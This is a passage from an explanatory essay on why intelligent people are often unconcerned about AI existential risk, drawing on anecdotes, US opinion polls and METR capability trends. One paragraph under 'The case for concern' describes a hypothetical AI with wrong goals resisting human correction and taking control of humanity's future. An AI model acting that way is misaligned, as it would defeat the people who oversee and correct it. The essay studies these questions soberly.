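# Why intelligent, inquisitive people are often unconcerned about AI progress and existential risk

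## The puzzle and the kinds of unconcern

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A number of researchers, some of them at the companies that build these systems, think the risk is large enough to worry about now. Many educated people who read widely and enjoy a difficult argument give little thought to the risk or to AI progress. Unconcern here means not worrying about AI progress or its risks, whether a person has not heard of them, does not believe in them, or believes in them without feeling or doing anything. Worried people attribute unconcern to causes ranging from ignorance to denial, while the unconcerned say the worriers are wrong.

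Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has described what conversations with friends are like for someone worried about AI. His friends know that he works on AI risk, and eventually one of them asks what he has been doing. He answers honestly, and the bleaker his answer gets, the kinder the friend becomes. This annoys him because the friend is responding to his state of mind rather than to a danger that, if real, threatens the friend too. He is also a little ashamed of his annoyance, because the friend is trying to help.

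He has tried several responses. Changing the subject keeps the peace but wastes a chance to talk about something he thinks is tremendously important. Discussing what governments could do prompts many questions about China, Trump and market forces. He concedes that these questions are fair, and so hard that even a moderately clever friend playing devil's advocate will probably win the argument and conclude that someone without a workable plan should stop going on about the problem. That conclusion does not follow, because a danger can be real and have no known remedy. He has also tried saying outright that he and his friend are talking past each other, and at least once the conversation turned sour.

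Readers of his post disagreed about what lies behind the sympathy. One thought the basic case for the risk is so simple that most people who argue against any risk at all probably have a subconscious motive for disbelief. This reader accepted that reasonable people can differ over probabilities and policies, and objected only to the view that the risk is practically zero. A second reader gave the counterexample of a philosophy professor, whom they described as open-minded, who had talked the matter through and had many doubts. The second reader had answers, but each needed a long discussion, and some of the harder questions stayed open. One was moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. A moral realist can argue that a machine far better than humans at reasoning would also be better at ethics, and would see that killing everyone is wrong. The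 reply is that a machine might get ethics wrong, or might not respond to moral reasons. The professor also had long experience of students, colleagues and other philosophers pressing strange ideas on him, and the second reader thought it understandable that one more had not alarmed him. The first reader conceded only that people reason badly more often than they had supposed.

The example of one professor, described second-hand by someone who disagrees with him, is enough to show that honest doubt exists, but not how common it is. Häggström gave a better reason for caution about attributing hidden motives to people. He imagined a deeply religious friend who fears that a sibling will burn in hell for a same-sex relationship, and who asks him for advice on the assumption that hell is real. Häggström would find it very hard not to sound condescending. His friends may be in the same position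 with him, because they like him but think his premise is false, and so can offer only sympathy. A friend who preferred not to think about the danger would offer the same sympathy, so he cannot tell from the conversation alone which kind of friend he has.

### The case for concern

The argument that Häggström's friends are declining runs roughly as follows. AI capabilities, meaning what systems can do in skilled hands, are rising fast, and may rise faster as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, this could lead to systems that match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and perhaps soon afterwards to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right,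 rather than writing its goals in directly, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour throughout training. Stating the right goal is also hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) attributes the danger to extraordinary competence, because a capable enough system that aims at an outcome can choose from a vast range of strategies, including extreme ones that its designers never considered. A system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it, and a more capable system would be more likely to succeed. Rendall and colleagues warn that humans could lose control of their own future in this way.

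The rise in AI capability is the easiest part of the puzzle to document. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and found that the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of them. A little over a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026). In December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) described two OpenAI models that broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, they faced no active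 defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

None of this settles whether people could keep control of a much more capable system. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) compiled the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. They cautioned that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Computer Weekly reported that they also judged AI systems not yet capable of bringing about such scenarios, and the evidence too thin to say when or how they might be. The report came out in February 2026, some months before the newest results above, but it still allows that a person could know the field well and stay calm.

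### Three acquaintances

Three invented acquaintances may help to keep different states of mind apart.

Ruth is a hospital pharmacist who reads a lot of history. In 2023 she asked a free chatbot about a drug interaction, noticed that its confident answer was wrong, and has not used it since. She does not know what AI can do now. The risk of extinction has never seemed worth assessing to her, so she has not concluded that it is small.

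Tomas teaches economics. AI agents write most of the code for his research, and he has read the best-known books on the dangers of AI. He puts the chance that AI will wipe people out at less than one in a thousand, and he can explain why at length.

Ingrid, a solicitor, puts the risk at 10% when asked, and she means it. She still pays into her pension and sleeps well, and she has never written to a politician about AI or given money to anyone working on the problem.

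A demonstration of a current AI agent would be news to Ruth, but Tomas has seen better ones and Ingrid would already agree with what it showed. A worried friend who makes the same case to all three will lose the interest of at least two of them.

Tomas has some prominent real counterparts. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that neither Cooper nor anyone else needed to worry about that scenario. Marcus also wrote that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, so this unconcern is limited to near-term extinction. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) likewise separates AI safety from "AI doom".

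Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied many such disagreements by using a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control in the long run, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about matters such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. So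 ignorance of the present is a poor explanation for the unconcern of someone like LeCun. It may still be a good one for Ruth, since guests invited onto a podcast to discuss AI are unlikely to be representative of people's friends.

Ingrid's condition is the odd one, and Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, describes it first-hand. Oliver claims no expertise, sees very serious people insisting that the danger is real, and asks what choice there is but to believe them. Then the trainers at the gym brought up the end of the world, unprompted, decided within thirty seconds that it would not happen, and moved on to the shoulder presses, which Oliver did.

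*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) compares AI to a hypothetical way of making nuclear power cheap and abundant that has a 10% chance of killing all human life at some point in the next 50 years. Wiggins expects that most people would hold off on using it. Yet when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, there was no similar reaction. The comparison applies to Ingrid, who accepts Hubinger's estimate, but not to Tomas, who rejects it, or Ruth, who has never heard it. Even Ingrid's situation differs from the hypothetical one, because the reader imagines deciding whether to build the power stations, and nobody has offered Ingrid a decision about AI.

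People also move between these positions. Häggström once found the issue somewhat abstract because he expected the great change from AI to be decades away. His estimates began to shrink around 2019, and in early 2023, when he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, he accepted that he had to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away. Even when the issue seemed abstract to him, he was intelligent and, as far as anyone can tell, not in denial.

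### Explaining a belief and refuting it

The dispute below Häggström's post was about motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, usually without the reasoner noticing. If Tomas reads every argument for the danger looking for the flaw, and stops as soon as he finds an objection that lets him relax, his reasoning is motivated even if the objection is good. Innocent explanations of unconcern involve no such wish. For example, Ruth's chatbot made a mistake and nobody has shown her a better one, and the professor had heard many strange ideas. Tomas may also have weighed the arguments and found them weak.

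Because the reasoner seldom notices the steering, asking Tomas about it or reading any arguments he has published will tell an onlooker little. Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasoning that people express, which need not match the private reasoning that produced the opinion. The same suspicion applies to worried people and to everyone else with a stake in the matter. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* describes industry leaders who stand to gain from grand predictions and probably believe them, and academics and artists who see AI as a threat to their livelihoods and have relaxed their standards for arguments against it, none of whom need be lying.

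Suppose, though, that someone could prove the charge, and that Tomas, who has two daughters, disbelieves in the danger because he cannot bear to think of their future. That would explain his belief without showing that it is false. Whether people could keep a superintelligent system under control depends on the system and the people who build it, not on his feelings. Philosophers call treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false the genetic fallacy. Häggström's friends commit it too if they trace his worry to an anxious temperament and dismiss it for that reason.

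The cause of a belief affects how much other people can learn from it. Suppose Ingrid, who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wipe people out, wonders what to make of Tomas's calm. She estimates that a person who had studied the question honestly would be this calm with probability 0.9 if AI is not going to wipe people out, and 0.3 if it is. The likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false) is then 0.3 divided by 0.9, or one third. Her odds of catastrophe fall from 1:9 to 1:27, which lowers her probability from 10% to about 3.6%. She then learns about the daughters and concludes that Tomas would have been calm in either case. The ratio becomes 1, and her estimate returns to 10%. It does not rise above 10%, because learning his motive makes his calm uninformative without making catastrophe more likely. Any arguments he gave her are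 as good or bad as they were before. Ruth's calm also has a ratio of about 1, because she has not looked into the question.

People are rarely unconcerned for just one reason. When Oliver's trainers said that there is always a scare, they were reasonably drawing on a record of false alarms. They may also have been taking their cue from the calm people lifting weights around them, and they may not have wanted to spend the morning talking about the end of the world. Any of these might have been enough on its own, which makes it hard to identify the causes by removing them one at a time. If a friend shows Ruth a current AI agent and she is impressed but no more worried, lack of exposure may still have been what kept her calm until then. She may now be calm for one of Tomas's reasons, or one of Ingrid's.

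## How many people are unconcerned, and who they are

American polls suggest that most people are concerned about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned (14%) or not concerned at all (11%). Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and they were not necessarily the same people who were unconcerned.

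Other polls have produced very different numbers. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 people in the spring how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, 45% were very or somewhat concerned, 38% were not and 18% were unsure. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in May and June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

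Depending on the poll, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans are worried. Opinion did not change that much in a year, and much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions.

### One opinion, several answers

Ingrid, the solicitor who puts the risk at 10%, could count as concerned or unconcerned depending on the poll's question. Quinnipiac asked about a threat AI could potentially pose, and she would call herself somewhat concerned about that. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, and at 10% she would say no. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, and Ingrid would have joined them. Landymore (2026) covered what was apparently the same poll, which Politico had published, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified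 of AI*, but Ingrid sleeps well even though she thinks AI could destroy humanity.

The YouGov and Quinnipiac polls don't specify when the catastrophe would happen. Someone who expects machines to supplant people in three centuries could consistently report concern in either poll and still feel calm now. Hubinger's estimate covers a single decade, and a poll about the next ten years might well find fewer people who think extinction is likely.

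The available answers also affect the results. YouGov's web form includes "not sure", and 18% of respondents ticked it. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and all but about 2% picked a level of concern. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its concerned share from 45% to about 54%, which closes roughly a third of the gap. Some of the rest may be a real change of opinion, because YouGov's poll came before the public warnings of September 2026 and Quinnipiac's came after them. The wording probably accounts for more, since it is easier to accept that AI could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. Ruth, who has never assessed the risk, would probably tick "not sure" online, but with an interviewer waiting on the telephone, she might form an opinion on the spot and say "somewhat concerned".

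AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the tables from an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, shows how much answers can depend on the options offered. When the choice was between no regulation of AI systems and a temporary ban on building more powerful ones, 63% chose the ban. When the same people had to choose between the ban and mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban. The institute also asked, in a single question, whether people agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed, and 84% agreed while 7% disagreed. Somebody who doubts the risk but would like Congress to look into it has no good way to answer that question, and people tend to agree with statements in polls.

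Telling a pollster that one is worried also commits the respondent to nothing, and "not concerned at all" may feel like a slightly disreputable answer to a question about human survival. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some idea of how firmly people hold their views on AI, because most of its panel answered twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States barely changed, from 41.9% to 39.5%. But many people changed their answers, and the changes mostly cancelled out. The correlation between each person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same relative position.

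Several of the polls behind alarming headlines measure concerns milder than extinction. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% feel more excited than concerned. Respondents could have had homework or customer service in mind. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said so, but that question was about pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer to extinction, reporting that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But harm includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, and Americans in that poll wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

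People are much more concerned about some other harms from AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), 45% about AI replacing human jobs, and 18% about the end of the human race. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing it by themselves. The argument that Häggström's friends decline is about AI agents acting by themselves, so a friend may be sincerely worried about AI and still have no interest in that argument.

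### Who the unconcerned are

None of these pollsters measured intelligence or inquisitiveness, and a university degree is a crude substitute for either. On the available evidence, graduates are slightly more likely than other Americans to be concerned about AI, but less likely to be frightened by it.

Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 for an earlier release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Among people with a four-year degree, 86% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 77% of people without one. Nearly all of the difference was in the "somewhat" answers, since 39% of people with a degree and 38% of those without were very concerned. CBS News (2026) split its May results by education for white respondents only, and the graduates among them were more pessimistic about jobs. The table compares these results with YouGov's and AIPI's.

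| What people told the pollster in 2026 | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% | 77% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (AIPI) | 57% | 55% |
| Serious risk of losing control, which Congress should address (AIPI) | 86% | 82% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs, white respondents (CBS News) | 73% | 66% |
| Scared about advances in AI (YouGov) | 18% | 26% |
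| AI will have a positive effect on society (YouGov) | 42% | 25% |
| Would choose a temporary ban over mandatory safety measures (AIPI) | 13% | 25% |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Only 320 of AIPI's respondents had degrees, so the four-point gap between 86% and 82% could easily be chance. The differences in fear, hope for society and support for a ban are less likely to be chance. The typical graduate in these tables thinks AI is a serious matter, expects some good to come of it and wants rules. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 14% of graduates were unconcerned about AI, so a group of educated friends who are all unconcerned would be unusual.

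But none of the rows is about extinction. Headline results on extinction mostly give totals or break answers down by politics, and only paying subscribers can see The Argument's full tables. Graduates may be more concerned than others about AI in general but less concerned that it will kill everyone. Their lower rate of fear and their preference for safety measures over a ban would both fit that.

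How much people think they know about AI is more revealing than their schooling. In a March Quinnipiac poll, half of those who felt they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew "hardly anything". But the unconcerned share was higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle. It was 26% among people who felt they knew hardly anything, 15% in each of the two middle groups, and 21% among people who felt they knew a great deal. This pattern would make sense if some people, like Ruth, are calm because they lack information, and others, like Tomas, are calm after taking in a lot of it. The evidence is thin, because only 14% of the sample, or about 200 people, claimed to know a great deal, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

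A YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, found that 36% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the figure was 49%. That group was small, but the result counts against the idea that everyone who looks into AI comes away reassured.

People who have worked in the technology industry hold similar views to adults in general, though fewer are undecided. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults how concerned they were about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI. Of those with experience in the industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults. Many technology jobs have no connection to AI, and AI researchers, who are surveyed separately, are too few to affect a national sample.

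Heavy users of AI are less pessimistic about it than non-users, the reverse of the pattern for self-described knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. This may be because people who dislike AI avoid it, rather than because using it reduces their concern. The question was also about effects on the country, not human survival.

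The national level of concern about extinction has changed little for most of the recent period of rapid AI progress. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, which makes YouGov's repeated question valuable. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults, and 46% were concerned. That November, in a sample of 1,989, YouGov (2023) found 43%. After the dip to 36% in late 2024, the figure recovered to 45% by the spring of 2026. Between November 2023 and the spring of 2026, the share who were not at all concerned fell from 23% to 16%, but the share who were unsure rose from 11% to 18%, and the share who were concerned rose by only two percentage points.

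A political gap has opened since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Liberals were, if anything, slightly less concerned than conservatives in 2023, so liberalism itself can't require a person to fear extinction by AI. Politics may also explain part of the apparent effect of education, because graduates in AIPI's sample had voted for Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 54% to 44%, while non-graduates had favoured Trump by 52% to 47%.

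### Worried, with other things to do

The Argument also asked voters for their top two issues, and 6% named AI. While 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, 25% thought so and did not name AI, which leaves only about 2% who thought so and named it. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore left AI out of their top two. Roughly two thirds of the voters who did name AI had some other reason, perhaps jobs or data centres. Both fractions are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

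The title of Jain's piece overstates the case by saying that these voters don't care. They could choose only two issues. A voter with a sick parent and rising rent may name health care and the cost of living and still care a good deal about AI, or may doubt that any politician could do much about it. Even so, it is odd to believe that humanity will probably die out and to rank the matter third or lower. That ranking makes more sense for voters who expect extinction in the distant future. For the others, Jain suggests that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, which is one of several possible reasons why a belief might not turn into worry.

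Prompting accounts for some of the contrast. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in Chapman University's annual survey, Americans are now more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or not having enough money for the future. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with 6%, but the survey names each fear. People can say they are afraid of AI even if they think about it only when asked, while bills regularly remind them of their money worries.

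The best way to find out how many people have AI on their minds would be to ask what has worried them lately, without suggesting any topics, and count how many mention AI. A question about top issues comes closer to this than Quinnipiac's question, which asks specifically how concerned people are about AI. Oliver's trainers would have been hard to classify in either kind of poll. They needed no prompting and had evidently thought about the end of the world, but only briefly.

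When YouGov began its series in April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three causes they thought most likely, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. So people who are "somewhat concerned" about AI may be somewhat concerned about several other possible causes of extinction too, and rarely think about any of them.

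### Friends as a sample

Even if three quarters of people say they are concerned, Häggström and others like him meet many who are unconcerned, partly because the remaining quarter is still a large group. Suppose somebody has twelve close friends, each with a one-in-four chance of being unconcerned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is unconcerned is 97%, and the chance that at least three are is 61%. Three unconcerned friends out of twelve can feel like a pattern, particularly to someone who is puzzled by those three and forgets the nine who are concerned.

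In practice, friends' views are not independent, because people tend to choose friends who resemble them, and those friends read similar newspapers, work in similar trades and vote in similar ways. Concern is at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, so two people with equally clever friends could encounter quite different levels of concern. A close group can also be nearly all calm or nearly all worried in a country where opinion is mixed. The polls above are all American, so they don't cover Häggström's friends in Gothenburg.

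Häggström learns something about his friends' views by talking to them, but their feelings about him also affect what they say. They can see that the subject distresses him, whereas a telephone pollster is a stranger with no visible stake in the answer. Some friends may play down their own worry to cheer him up, others may agree with him out of kindness, and a few may argue the opposite case because they enjoy arguing.

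Often the only evidence about a friend's view is that they never bring the subject up, and this is weak evidence that they are unconcerned. Suppose that a person who is concerned about the danger mentions it at 5% of dinners, and that an unconcerned person, who may want to complain about the fuss, mentions it at 1%. The probability that the friend doesn't mention it at a given dinner is then 0.95 if they are concerned and 0.99 if not, a likelihood ratio of about 0.96. If we start out 75% confident that the friend is concerned, one dinner without a mention lowers this to 74%, and ten lower it to about 67% if each counts as separate evidence. These rates are invented, but the result will be similar for any topic that even concerned people seldom mention. Few people discuss their pensions over dinner, but most would still tell a pollster that they were concerned about having enough to retire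 on.

Silence is much better evidence about salience, which is how much an issue occupies a person's attention. A friend who was preoccupied with the danger might raise it at half of all dinners, so the chance of ten silent dinners in a row would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher, because some preoccupied people keep quiet for fear of spoiling the evening. Still, after ten quiet dinners it is reasonable to think that the friend seldom thinks about the danger, though they would probably tell a Quinnipiac pollster that they were concerned.

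The people to explain fall into two groups. The smaller group is not worried. It made up about a quarter of American adults in Quinnipiac's September poll and 38% in YouGov's spring poll, in which another 18% were unsure. It includes both Ruth and Tomas. People in the larger group say they are worried but, like Ingrid, give the matter little attention.

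## Not having seen what current AI can do

Ruth, the hospital pharmacist, has not used a chatbot since one got a drug interaction wrong in 2023. If she ignores AI because she hasn't seen what it can do now, her reason is innocent.

### How an old impression lasts

Each thing Ruth did was reasonable. She tried the free version and tested it on a question whose answer she knew. When it failed, she judged it as she would a colleague, since a pharmacist who is confidently wrong about a drug interaction is probably unreliable about much else. AI systems fail less predictably, and a model that gets an easy question wrong may write a working program a minute later. But Ruth had decided the AI was no good and had no reason to try it again, so her opinion was still based on what she saw in 2023, even though the models had changed.

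Since then, friends have sent Ruth clips of chatbots making absurd mistakes, and each has looked to her like confirmation, though the clips are very weak evidence. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, and one in a million went absurdly wrong, there would be more than 900 absurd conversations a week to choose from. Ruth would see funny clips whether the best systems were poor or superb, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same caution applies to clips of AI doing something astonishing, since people pick those out too.

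Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote in an April 2026 post on X that he thought many people had tried ChatGPT's free tier at some point and let it settle their view of AI. Paying for the newest model would not necessarily change their minds, because the most dramatic recent progress has been in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy, whose post was covered in Axios' *The three realities of AI*, gave two reasons. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on a program but not by reading a wedding speech. Businesses will also pay most for technical work, so AI companies put most of their effort there.

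Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, support Karpathy's point about uneven progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A philosophy professor who tried the best available model on his own subject last month might well have been disappointed, and he would have been right about what he saw.

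People who try AI again can also be misled. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best, with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. People naturally assume that an AI they can talk to is the most advanced one. If Ruth had tried AI again that month using voice mode, she would have been testing technology about two years old.

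Few people use the strongest systems. Axios put the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers at more than 50 million worldwide, or roughly one in eighteen weekly users, and only a fraction of those subscribers run coding agents. Nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly for basic searches. The subscriber figure leaves out people who pay for competing products, and educated professionals may be more likely than most people to pay. Even so, almost nobody has watched an agent work unaided for an hour.

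### Shumer's warning

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote *Something big is happening in AI* for the people in his life who don't work in AI. He had been giving them a polite version of what he thought, because the honest one made him sound mad. Shumer (2026) described telling an AI what application he wanted, leaving for four hours and returning to find it built and tested. He agreed that people who had found ChatGPT unimpressive in 2023 or early 2024 were right at the time. But he estimated that the free version was over a year behind the paid one, and compared judging AI by the free version to judging smartphones by a flip phone.

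Shumer began by asking readers to remember February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper because of a virus overseas would have seemed eccentric. About three weeks later, the whole world had changed. The comparison shows that a calm majority can be wrong, but it isn't evidence that the majority is wrong about AI, because Shumer picked a case in which the alarmed people turned out to be right.

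Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, accepted that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, but objected to the alarm. They wrote that opening with a pandemic that killed millions, as Shumer did, was bound to frighten people, and that panic had not served people well even in the pandemic. They also thought Shumer contradicted himself by claiming that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future while describing how he built applications from a few sentences of English, which anyone could do. That objection is weaker, because being able to use a tool gives a person no say over what its makers build next.

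A more damaging reply concerns how well AI does outside tests. Shumer told readers that if AI could even partly do a task, it would almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For September, the forecasting method implied that the best models could do tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% chance of success. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about twelve minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Naam still calls the technology impressive, and discusses the objection that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of both companies. But somebody who knows these figures could reasonably think that Shumer was generalising from unusually good results.

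Shumer's essay is mostly about jobs, and so is much of the reply. A reader could believe all of the essay, buy the subscription he recommends, start saving money and still think AI will never threaten anyone's life.

### How far out an old impression can be

METR's main measure is the time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each task in a set, usually by timing them, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a newly hired expert two hours, though the agent may need only a few minutes.

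If the time horizon doubles every six months, a person whose view of AI is 18 months old, or three doublings behind, is picturing systems with an eighth of the current time horizon. Most of METR's published doubling times are shorter than six months, though its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives different figures depending on where the trend starts.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in time horizon |
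|---|---|---|
| Six months (the example above) | 3 | 8 times |
| 196 days (METR, models since 2019) | 2.8 | 7 times |
| 131 days (METR, models since 2023) | 4.2 | 18 times |
| 89 days (METR, models since 2024) | 6.2 | about 70 times |

The 131-day figure rests on more models than the 89-day one and describes the present better than the 196-day one, so 18 times is a sensible central estimate. METR found in its November update that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

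Ruth's impression is more than 18 months old. METR estimates that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of three and a half minutes, and the free chatbot she used was probably weaker. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon.

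Ruth's factor of 200 doesn't mean that AI has become 200 times as clever. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and Ruth's figure includes the easier one. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, so they have little in common with a pharmacist's work. METR warns that most jobs are messier than its tasks, and that agents do worse on messy work.

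### Misjudging exponential growth

People who know that AI is improving may still underestimate how much. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people exponential growth in numbers or graphs and asked them to continue it by intuition. Their guesses were far too low. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. For example, a series that begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 passes 20,000 only five steps later, and hardly anyone guesses a number that large.

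*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) examines the same error in household finances, where it leads people to underestimate the interest rate on a loan and the future value of savings. In American survey data, households that made larger errors tended to borrow more and save less. So people appear to make the error outside the laboratory too, even when it costs them money.

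*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists exponential growth bias among the barriers that stop people from engaging with warnings of extinction. It also reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. That ranking doesn't show that the bias was responsible, because people may care more about their children than about an abstract catastrophe, or may not have believed the warning.

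The bias also fits Ruth poorly. People in the experiments were shown a series and underestimated how fast it would grow, whereas Ruth has a single observation from 2023 and hasn't extrapolated from it at all. The bias would better fit someone who reads about each new model, finds it a bit better than the last, and expects a few more such steps over the next few years.

Understanding exponential growth does not guarantee a good forecast either. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, the professional AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and called the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had used an exponential trend, but it was unclear how fast the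 horizon was doubling. Naam's figures suggest that people can also overestimate progress, by assuming that a trend measured on tidy tasks will hold for ordinary work.

### Whether keeping up is worth the trouble

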